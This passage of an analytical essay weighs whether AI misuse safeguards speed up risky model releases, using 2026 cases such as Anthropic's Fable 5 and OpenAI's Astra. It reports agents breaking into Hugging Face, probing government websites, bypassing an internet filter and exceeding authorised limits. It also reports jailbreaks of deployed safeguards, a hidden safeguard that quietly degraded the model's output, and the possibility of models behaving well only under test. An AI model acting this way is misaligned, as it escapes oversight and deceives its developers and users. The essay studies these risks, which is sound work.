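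US agencies take a similar view. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and concludes that it significantly shortens their development times and reduces their training costs. The accusers are commercial or national rivals of the companies they accuse. One of those companies, Moonshot, has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

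Distillation matters for misuse because the new model can learn what the old one knows without inheriting its safeguards. Blocking dangerous requests does not fully prevent this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also work in attacks. Distillation could therefore remove much of the delay before open models catch up with closed ones.

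The effect on misalignment is less certain. If distillation keeps more developers close to the leaders, it probably intensifies the competition that makes all of them careless and leaves the leaders less room to slow down. But a copied model mostly reproduces existing abilities, and a pessimist may be more afraid of the leading companies than of those catching up. Preventing distillation also protects the leaders' revenue, some of which pays for their next models. On balance, preventing distillation probably reduces *m* a little, mainly by making it easier for the leaders to slow down if they want to.

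Safeguards teams can do a lot about distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

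Both companies measured their own success, and Anthropic calls its evidence early. Anthropic can't count harvesting it doesn't detect. Cutting harvested data by 90 percent also doesn't necessarily cut what the model trained on it learns by 90 percent, since that model probably learns more from the first million examples than from the tenth million.

Distillers can also move elsewhere, as other attackers do. IBTimes UK reports anonymous claims that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, but stresses that nobody has published technical evidence. Infobae describes a smaller shift that Anthropic says it observed itself. Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Stronger safeguards on the best model at least left Z.ai copying a weaker one.

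### Aligned models in the wrong hands

The remaining link between the risks is that successful alignment could increase the risk of misuse. This link should interest pessimists most, because it matters if the alignment they hope for is achieved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity for its own purposes, while an aligned one does what some person or group wants, which may be to dominate everyone else. Someone with malicious plans needs a system that follows instructions to carry them out reliably.

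They don't think this follows from the meaning of alignment. If an AGI were aligned with the interests of everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment can also be static, where the system keeps the goals people originally gave it, or dynamic, where it follows their changing wishes. Dynamic alignment makes misuse easier, because a malicious operator can keep giving the system new orders.

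They argue that, in practice, many current methods do make misuse easier. Training a model on human ratings makes it more helpful and honest, so it also gives better instructions for making a poison. Refusal training counteracts this only until somebody retrains the model. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester played an anti-AI radical, the model proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never released that version.

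This is not a good reason for a pessimist to give up on alignment. If alignment research cuts *m* from 0.9 to 0.8, misuse risk would have to rise from 0.05 to more than 0.52 to cancel the benefit. For someone who thinks the research cuts *m* from 0.2 to 0.1, a rise to about 0.16 would be enough.

But it is a reason to value misuse work more than the formula implies. If misuse catastrophes happen mainly when alignment succeeds, preventing them protects the futures that the pessimist hopes for. In the extreme case, all of the 5 percent misuse risk falls within the 10 percent chance that humanity escapes misalignment, which leaves only a 5 percent chance of a good future. A one-point cut in misuse risk then raises that chance by a full point, ten times as much as when the risks are independent. A one-point cut in *m* raises it by only half a point, since half of the aligned futures still end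 in misuse. The real effect is probably much smaller than in this extreme case, because some misuse, such as an engineered epidemic, doesn't need an aligned AGI.

The engineer's classifiers would cover only part of this danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish misuse by users from misuse by the people who build the system, and they call misuse by builders the most straightforward case. A filter on customers' requests does not stop a company's own leaders, or a government that controls them, from training an AGI to serve their ambitions. For misuse by users, they recommend robustness research, which includes making models resist jailbreaks. Because this research makes a model's behaviour more stable without giving it new goals, they see no comparably direct way for the research to cause a misuse catastrophe.

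## Whether safeguards bring risky models to market sooner

Jailbreak research may not directly cause a catastrophe, but it could contribute to one indirectly. If a company is holding back a model because criminals might misuse it, good safeguards let the company start selling it. A misalignment pessimist may think the sale makes the world more dangerous, because it helps pay for a stronger model or pushes competitors to hurry. A safeguards engineer would have to subtract that harm from the harm the safeguards prevent.

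The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued more generally that solving safety problems that are visible to decision-makers may do harm. Claude Fable 5 is a good test of this idea because Anthropic said publicly that the model's release depended on safeguards.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's June launch announcement, the company had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

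In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has no cyber classifiers. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5.

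The hurry affected the design of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, so most biology questions went to a weaker model at first. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company had wanted to make the model generally accessible "in a safe manner as soon as we could".

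One safeguard was hidden from users. Anthropic didn't want customers to use Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, so when it detected such work, it planned to make the model less effective at it without telling the customer. It disclosed this in the model's system card, a long document of safety tests, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Many users were furious. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and apologised. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, and that hiding the safeguard had allowed the company to ship quickly.

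On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained the extra classifier that blocks the reported method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

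Safeguards therefore twice helped determine whether the public could use this model. Anthropic set the condition the first time, and the government set it the second time.

### OpenAI's path to Astra

OpenAI faced a similar situation two months later, in August, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company slowed the model's development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risk.

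OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, which began that month. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that most customers would get the model, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

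OpenAI set broader conditions than the one Anthropic had announced in April. It required protection against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions on its own, and applied the second requirement to models still in development. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Better misuse classifiers alone would therefore not have been enough to release Astra, because its release also required work against misalignment.

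Both companies set their own conditions and judged for themselves when they had met them, and both met them quickly. Anthropic went from a restricted model to a public one in about two months, and OpenAI met its conditions only a few weeks after its first warning about Astra.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing, and it released Fable 5 eight days later. The listing was still months away, although The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* presented the launch as coming days before a potentially record-breaking listing. Anthropic did not file publicly until 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The dates alone are weak evidence that the listing drove the launch.

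The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had delayed those models, many customers would have kept paying for older ones, but some would probably have left for competitors.

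Safeguards protect this income by making a release acceptable and preventing scandals. Anthropic warned investors that mismanaging safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Investors therefore have good reasons to pay for classifiers even if they never think about misalignment.

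But safeguards also cost Anthropic some sales. The company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. Its revenue growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, names the 30-day data retention rule on Fable as one cause of the slowdown, along with several unpopular models and the strength of Astra. When Cunningham and colleagues introduced their cheaper classifiers, they wrote that the older system's computing cost and refusal rate had made it less practical to deploy. Cheaper classifiers make a company more willing to protect a model it would have sold anyway, but they also make it easier to sell a model it would otherwise have kept back.

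A list of risks in a share offering is partly legal protection, so it isn't a reliable guide to what managers believe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company and so understates how much it would give up for safety. The filing itself contains some evidence for this. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to do.

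### What would happen without the safeguards

When users complained about Fable 5's false alarms, Mowshowitz replied, "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos," and added, "The alternative is Opus." In his view, Anthropic would not have sold the model without safeguards, so customers would otherwise have had the weaker Opus 4.8 for everything.

If he is right, Fable 5's safeguards enabled its release and prevented no misuse, because without them the public would not have had the model to misuse. They may even have added a little misuse, since a few attackers will get past them. But if Anthropic would have sold the model anyway, the safeguards prevented a great deal of misuse.

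There is also a less dramatic possibility, which is that other people would have finished the same safeguards a little later. To compare these cases, suppose that a model is on sale for a year. Without safeguards, attackers use it to kill 1,000 people, and with them 100. If the company keeps the model back, it kills nobody. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in the examples below unless they come from a named source.)

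| What the company does if the safeguards aren't ready | Effect of having them ready on deaths from misuse | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model back all year | 100 more | A year earlier |
| Sells it unprotected all year | 900 fewer | None |
| Waits a month until others finish them | 8 more | A month earlier |
| Sells it unprotected for a month until others finish them | 75 fewer | None |

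Safeguard work can't have both its largest estimated benefit and its largest estimated effect on the release date, because the two estimates rest on opposite assumptions about what the company would have done without the safeguards. An engineer who takes credit for preventing 900 deaths assumes the company would have sold the model unprotected, while a critic who blames the engineer for bringing the release forward by a year assumes the company would have held the model back and nobody else would have finished the work.

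If nobody knows what the company would have done, both effects shrink. Let *p* be the chance that it would have kept the model back all year. The expected number of deaths prevented is then

(1 − p) × 900 − p × 100

At *p* = 0.5 this is 400, and the engineer's team also has to accept half of the release effect. At *p* = 0.8 it is 100, with four fifths of the release effect. At *p* = 0.9 it is zero, because the safeguards stop 90 percent of the harm. In general, safeguards prevent misuse on balance only if the share of harm they stop is larger than *p*.

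For Fable 5 in June 2026, *p* was probably high for a wait of a few weeks. Anthropic had already kept Mythos-level ability from the public for two months, and after 12 June the government would not let it sell the model without changes. A wait of a year is much less likely. By September OpenAI was selling a model with critical cyber abilities, and a company that gets most of its revenue from recent models could not easily have held back its own. Anthropic had also shown that it could find more staff when a launch depended on them. The most realistic alternative therefore seems to be a wait of a month or two until others finish the work, which makes both effects small.

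Anthropic also had the cruder option of blocking whole subjects, as it did at first with biology, so a better biology classifier would not have brought the launch forward much. It would have made the product more useful to biologists, which has some value, but neither side is arguing about that benefit.

The answer could be different at another company. FAR.AI cheaply got past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 while both models were on sale. A company that sells poorly protected models doesn't wait for strong safeguards, so the same engineer would prevent more misuse there and speed up the release less. But its managers may not want to pay for the work or put up with the false alarms.

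One extra person changes the date only slightly. If 50 people would finish the safeguards in 60 days, a fifty-first would bring the date forward by about 1.2 days, assuming the work divides perfectly. The real figure is probably smaller, because Anthropic could have moved one more person from another team. Anthropic has not said which teams it took people from. If some of them were alignment researchers, an outside hire might have let one of them continue that work.

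### How an earlier release could raise misalignment risk

Pessimists usually worry most that a company will spend part of the revenue from a new model on training a stronger one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Some of that computing was for serving customers, so less than $8.95 billion went into training.

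A brief delay would not have left Anthropic short of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If a quarter of that came from Fable 5, a one-month delay would have cost at most about $1.4 billion, or 1 percent of its cash.

Over several years, revenue matters much more. Rijo puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, which the company can pay only if its sales keep growing or investors expect them to grow. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business. Repeated late releases could therefore make its future models smaller, though one late release would probably change nothing.

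Releases also put pressure on competitors. A company losing customers to Fable 5 may cut its own tests short to release a competing model sooner. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September, so these companies clearly respond to one another. It is less clear how much faster they can release models. OpenAI was already developing Astra, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so its rivals knew what they had to match two months before the public could buy it.

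A release also puts many more agents to work in many more places. Suppose that one task in 100 million ends with an agent doing something seriously harmful that nobody asked for. That would happen three or four times a year if a small group of partners ran a million tasks a day, and about once a day if the public ran 100 million. Anthropic took this wider exposure into account. Mowshowitz notes that its risk assessment for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included dangers that the company had not considered for the restricted Mythos Preview, such as the model sabotaging research at other AI developers that use it. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, although higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

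Those other developers might also use the model to build stronger AI faster, which the hidden safeguard was meant to prevent. Mowshowitz thinks the motive was partly commercial and partly about safety. Either way, a safeguard that stops customers from doing frontier AI research removes some of the harm that a pessimist expects from a release. An engineer who worked on that classifier would have a better answer to the pessimist than one who worked on the biology classifier.

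### Why keeping a model back may not help much

A model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that ran without the safeguards used in its public products, so keeping those agents from customers would not have prevented the attack. If the catastrophe pessimists fear starts inside a developer's own data centre, the previous model's release date matters only through its effect on money and competition.

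The developer can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would do the work of building their successors. A company with that plan gets much of the benefit of a new model as soon as it is trained. In the short run, its research might go faster without customers, since serving them uses computing power. Anthropic was short of capacity in June and planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans after two weeks unless it could find more. It could partly solve this problem by buying more computing power. Rijo reports that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned a profit into a loss.

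A public release also lets more outsiders examine the model and the company. Amazon's researchers reported their bypass within three days of the launch, and users forced Anthropic to drop the hidden safeguard in two days. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers.

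This argument is weaker than it looks. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model's safeguards before the launch, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had assessed its ability to automate AI research. Neither organization needed a public release to do this. The public mostly added information about jailbreaks and how the company treated its customers. A misaligned model that behaves well while people are watching could have millions of ordinary conversations without anyone noticing a problem.

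Holding a model back also means losing some benefits. Companies use these models to fix software flaws, and biologists use them to look for drugs. Those benefits belong in the comparison, though a pessimist may think they are small next to the chance of extinction.

### Fear of misuse as a reason to race

Apart from any safeguards, worrying about misuse can make an AI company move faster. Suppose the head of the company thinks the greatest danger is a powerful system in the hands of a ruthless competitor or a hostile government, and that their own company is the most responsible in the field. The obvious plan is then to build such a system first and use it to protect everyone else. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is misalignment would consider this one of the worst plans, because it leaves the least time to make the system safe.

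The plan requires both beliefs, because a leader who fears misuse but has no special confidence in their own company would have less reason to hurry. A company following the plan would work as fast as possible internally and sell only enough to pay for the next model, so releasing few products wouldn't show that it was cautious.

Anthropic has used part of this reasoning. In February 2026 it revised its policy and withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It wrote in the revised policy, quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in the October filing, where it is willing to slow down with the rest of the industry but not alone. A leader who feared misalignment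 might also want the most careful developer to stay in front, so this position doesn't prove that fear of misuse drives the company.

A classifier engineer contributes little to this kind of racing, because the classifier does not change what the company's leaders think of their rivals. A threat investigator might contribute more. Reports of Chinese groups stealing data or copying Claude's reasoning help catch those groups, but people can also use them to argue that America must win. Apart from speed, people who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment mostly want the same things, including outside audits, licences, control over computing power and models that resist jailbreaks.

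### How much extra misalignment risk cancels the benefit

In the formula with two risks, the chance of a good future is (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*), where *m* is the misalignment risk and *u* is the misuse risk. Suppose safeguards cut *u* from 0.05 to 0.04 but lead to releases that raise *m*. The table shows how much *m* would have to rise to cancel the benefit.

| Starting value of m | Rise in m that cancels the benefit | The same rise as a share of the chance of avoiding misalignment |
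|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 points | 1.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 points | 1.04% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 points | 1.04% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 points | 1.04% |

For a pessimist at *m* = 0.9, a rise in misalignment risk from 90 to 90.1 percent is enough to cancel the benefit of cutting misuse risk by one percentage point. The release effect therefore has to be only about a tenth as large as the direct benefit to cancel it. At *m* = 0.2, it has to be more than eight tenths as large. By this reasoning, pessimists should be far more suspicious of safeguard work than other people.

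But the last column is the same in every row. If a release reduces the chance of avoiding misalignment by a fixed fraction *f*, the chance of a good future becomes (1 − m)(1 − f)(1 − u). The factor (1 − m) is the same with and without the safeguards, so it cancels when we compare the two. The safeguards are therefore worth having for both the pessimist and the optimist if *f* is below 1.04 percent.

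The fixed fraction seems closer to the truth than a fixed number of points. Adding a tenth of a percentage point of misalignment risk would raise *m* from 0.999 to 1, and it's hard to see why selling a model a month early would make disaster certain. Still, the fraction may depend on why someone is pessimistic, because a lost month of research matters if alignment is possible but slow and changes almost nothing if alignment is close to impossible.

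In the slow case, suppose that researchers have ten years before dangerous AI arrives, with the same small chance of solving alignment in each month. At *m* = 0.9, losing one month lowers their chance of success from 10 percent to 9.92 percent, a relative loss of about 0.8 percent. At *m* = 0.2, it lowers their chance from 80 percent to 79.7 percent, a relative loss of about 0.3 percent. This loss is smaller because they would probably have solved the problem before the last month anyway. The pessimist therefore has between two and three times as much reason to worry about lost time, much less than the factor of eight in the table.

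In the earlier example, one more classifier engineer cut *u* by one chance in 20,000. At *m* = 0.9, that benefit disappears if the engineer's work brings dangerous AI forward by about five hours. The same engineer brought one release forward by 1.2 days, so the job does net harm if each day of earlier release brings dangerous AI forward by more than about four hours. Four hours per day seems too high for a single release by one company that has plenty of cash and rivals close behind. But nobody has measured this effect, and someone who thinks releases keep the whole race going could reasonably disagree.

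The limit is much lower if misuse is unlikely to destroy the long-run future. With *u* at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the engineer prevents a tenth as much harm, and the job does net harm if releasing a model a day earlier brings dangerous AI more than about 24 minutes closer. It would be hard to be confident that the true figure is below that.

The problem remains even if we count only people alive today. If there is a 90 percent chance that misaligned AI will kill eight billion people, they lose an expected total of about 820,000 years of life if it happens one hour sooner. In the earlier example, preventing four expected deaths from an ordinary epidemic saved 50 years of life, so hastening the catastrophe by a fraction of a second would cancel that benefit. A pessimist who takes a safeguards job to save lives in the meantime therefore needs to think that the work has practically no effect on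 when dangerous AI arrives. That is most plausible for work on models already on sale, at a company that would keep selling them with or without one more engineer.

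## The argument that solving visible problems can do harm

Safety work other than misuse safeguards could also bring a release forward. Wei Dai made the general case in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a model over it, and illegible if they overlook it or find it too obscure to act on.

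His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while it has a safety problem they understand.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings forward the date when they deploy very powerful AI.
3. Other problems could also be catastrophic, but leaders don't understand them and may well deploy the system anyway.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those obscure problems.
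5. For someone whose main concern is human survival, work on well-understood problems therefore has low or even negative value.

Dai concludes that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait until somebody solves it. Solving a problem that leaders ignore does good, but once they take it seriously, solving it can do harm by removing a reason to wait. Dai thinks people who care about human survival should then consider moving to another problem.

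Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists obscure problems that he has tried to explain over the years. One is that human morality may largely be a product of competition for status, with frightening results. Another is that AI could give some people so much power that it corrupts their values. Both could remain even if an AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. Dai thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, focuses too much on takeover by misaligned systems. If someone found a way to align AI, the public would see no further reason to hold it back, even though the other problems would remain.

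### Misuse as a clear case

Dai's post doesn't discuss misuse safeguards, but when a reader asked for an example of a legible problem, his answer included models that help terrorists build bioweapons on demand. The example fits because a minister without technical knowledge can understand why a model shouldn't explain how to make a pathogen, and a company can write test questions and count the dangerous answers. It is much harder to test whether a model would seize power if it had the chance.

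It is a small step to infer that the engineer's job is the kind of work Dai warns about. If fear of bioweapons is keeping models from being released, a good biology classifier helps to get them released. One commenter drew a mild version of this conclusion, saying the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting people from AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

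The argument also counts against many of the jobs the engineer might take instead. Dai got the idea after he felt inexplicably bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. In the discussion of his follow-up, he wrote that alignment work at AI companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems. He would make exceptions for people who can explain why the problems they work on aren't legible, and for people trying to make obscure problems clearer to their colleagues. An engineer who turns down the safeguards job because of Dai's argument would therefore need a special reason to accept an ordinary alignment job at the same company.

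### Objections to the reasoning

One commenter thought Dai's model was too simple even for Carlsmith's case. Carlsmith's work would improve the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that the company would delay a model because that document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. This is a good defence of Carlsmith's work, but it applies less well to the classifier engineer's, because companies do make releases depend on misuse safeguards.

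The same commenter argued that problems become easier to solve as they become visible, because researchers can reproduce them in experiments. Work on a danger may therefore be most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when many people can already see the problem. If the commenter is right, Dai's conclusion may apply less widely in practice, because he compared problems that were equally easy to solve.

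Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that nobody should make a clear improvement because other people will respond to it badly. The commenter wrote that the standard reply is "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response. The commenter saw capabilities research as different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable model also does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it.

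The harm from one more classifier engineer depends on how much an earlier release speeds up dangerous AI, so neither side can settle the question by pointing to the form of the argument. Similarly, better brakes may tempt drivers to go faster, but whether they save lives depends on how much faster people drive. In the previous section's example, the engineer did net harm only if each day of earlier release brought dangerous AI forward by more than about four hours.

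Dai also reports an objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Dai's paraphrase, Christiano argues that solving a visible problem can be a step towards solving an obscure one, because researchers who align today's models gain knowledge and skills they will need for systems too capable for people to check directly. Dai doubts some details of this dependence and would also ask Christiano whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. Christiano's objection supports misuse work only to the extent that what engineers learn from it helps with misalignment.

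Another worry about human feedback, which other participants seem to credit to John Wentworth, is that researchers often solve visible problems in ways that make the hidden ones worse. On this view, that harm matters more than any unfounded confidence the solutions give people. A model rewarded for answers people like could, for example, learn to conceal its faults instead of correcting them. Refusal training might have a similar effect because it changes the model's own behaviour. A separate classifier leaves the model as it was, so the objection applies less to classifiers than to refusal training.

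### Do known problems stop a release?

The argument depends on its first premise, which one commenter under Dai's post called "the halt assumption" and doubted. The commenter gave the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if it were clearly shown to have a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

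Replying to a similar objection, Dai said his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by problems that would actually stop a deployment. This fixes the logic, but it limits the argument to problems that do stop companies from deploying.

Anthropic's written policy is evidence against the premise. In February 2026, the company withdrew the pledge to pause in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

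A critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concludes that Anthropic has also taken back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. The review objects that the new policy has no mechanism for stopping a release. It also warns that Anthropic may lose the practical ability to pause, because the policy no longer gives the company a reason to maintain it. Anthropic was always able to change the old pledge, and did, but the embarrassment of breaking a public promise gives a company some reason to keep it.

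Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because criminals might misuse it, and it waited for classifiers before releasing Fable 5. These decisions fit the new policy if Anthropic thought its models were well ahead of its competitors' in hacking ability. They also show that a company can hold back a particular model even if it refuses to promise a general pause.

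OpenAI has held back a model because of how the model itself behaved. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

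Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This tests the first premise better than any written policy does, because OpenAI gave up a planned release.

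But it was not a very hard test, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and customers could keep paying for a strong model. OpenAI has since published test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be stronger evidence if a company held back a model it needed to catch up with its rivals. Google and xAI were selling models that FAR.AI could jailbreak cheaply, so poor misuse safeguards evidently don't stop some companies from selling a model.

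The first premise therefore seems true of some companies and some problems, usually for weeks or months, which may not be long enough to help much. Dai's list includes the possibility that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity is safe only if researchers solve ten independent problems, and that they have a 10 percent chance of having solved each one after a one-year pause and a 90 percent chance after a nine-year pause. Their chance of having solved all ten is one in ten billion after the short pause and about 35 percent after the long one.

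If the real situation resembles this, the delay of a month or two that a missing classifier might cause is the less valuable kind, and the engineer does little harm by ending it. A short delay would be more valuable if researchers were already close to solving everything.

### When misalignment also blocks the release

A company that waits until it has dealt with every problem it knows about will release its model when it finishes the slowest piece of work:

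release date = the later of (misuse safeguards ready, known misalignment fixed)

The table shows what happens if an extra engineer gets the misuse safeguards ready in month 3 instead of month 4. The dates are invented.

| What the company finds when it tests for misalignment | Release without the engineer | Release with the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that takes until month 2 to fix | Month 4 | Month 3 |
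| A problem that takes until month 6 to fix | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| A problem it can't fix | No release | No release |
| Nothing | Month 4 | Month 3 |

GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the second or third row. OpenAI had shelved it over its behaviour, so a better biology classifier would not have got it to market. Fable 5 is closer to the last row. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, so the launch depended mainly on misuse safeguards.

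If misuse safeguards are the last obstacle in only half of releases, the engineer speeds up releases by half as much on average. In the earlier example, the average release then comes 0.6 days sooner instead of 1.2, and the job does net harm only if each day of earlier release brings dangerous AI closer by more than about eight hours. As companies start to take their models' misbehaviour more seriously, solving misuse alone should do less to speed up releases.

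But misalignment can block a release only if somebody detects it. An agent that contacts an outside chatbot during training leaves a record that staff can find. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until after the release. The company would then be in the last row of the table with a dangerous model, and an unsolved misuse problem might be the only thing keeping that model off the market. Dai's argument should worry the engineer most in this case, because the delay, even though it happened for the wrong reason, would give researchers time to find the misalignment.

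One commenter traced much of the disagreement over Dai's post to differing expectations about what leaders will understand by the time they are about to deploy AI that could transform society. Many researchers who work on current models expect alignment problems to become obvious as AI gets more capable. Dai is more pessimistic, at least about the philosophical problems on his list. The events at OpenAI in 2026 support the researchers' expectation to some extent, because agents misbehaved openly and the company responded. They are much weaker evidence about systems that hide their aims, and almost no evidence about the problems that would remain if AI were aligned.

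### Visible harm as a spur to regulation

Some pessimists may also suspect that safeguards could do harm by leaving the public complacent, if they prevent a terrible attack that would have pushed governments into strict regulation.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) makes a related argument about open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. The author estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. But the author also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and thinks open models reduce this risk by helping outside researchers do safety work and making society more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

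In a world of eight billion people, 100,000 expected deaths equal a one in 80,000 chance that everyone dies. Someone who thinks that AI takeover is likely and would kill everyone could therefore justify an enormous number of deaths if the resulting public awareness reduced that risk even slightly. But an equal effect in the other direction would cancel the benefit, and nobody can measure effects this small.

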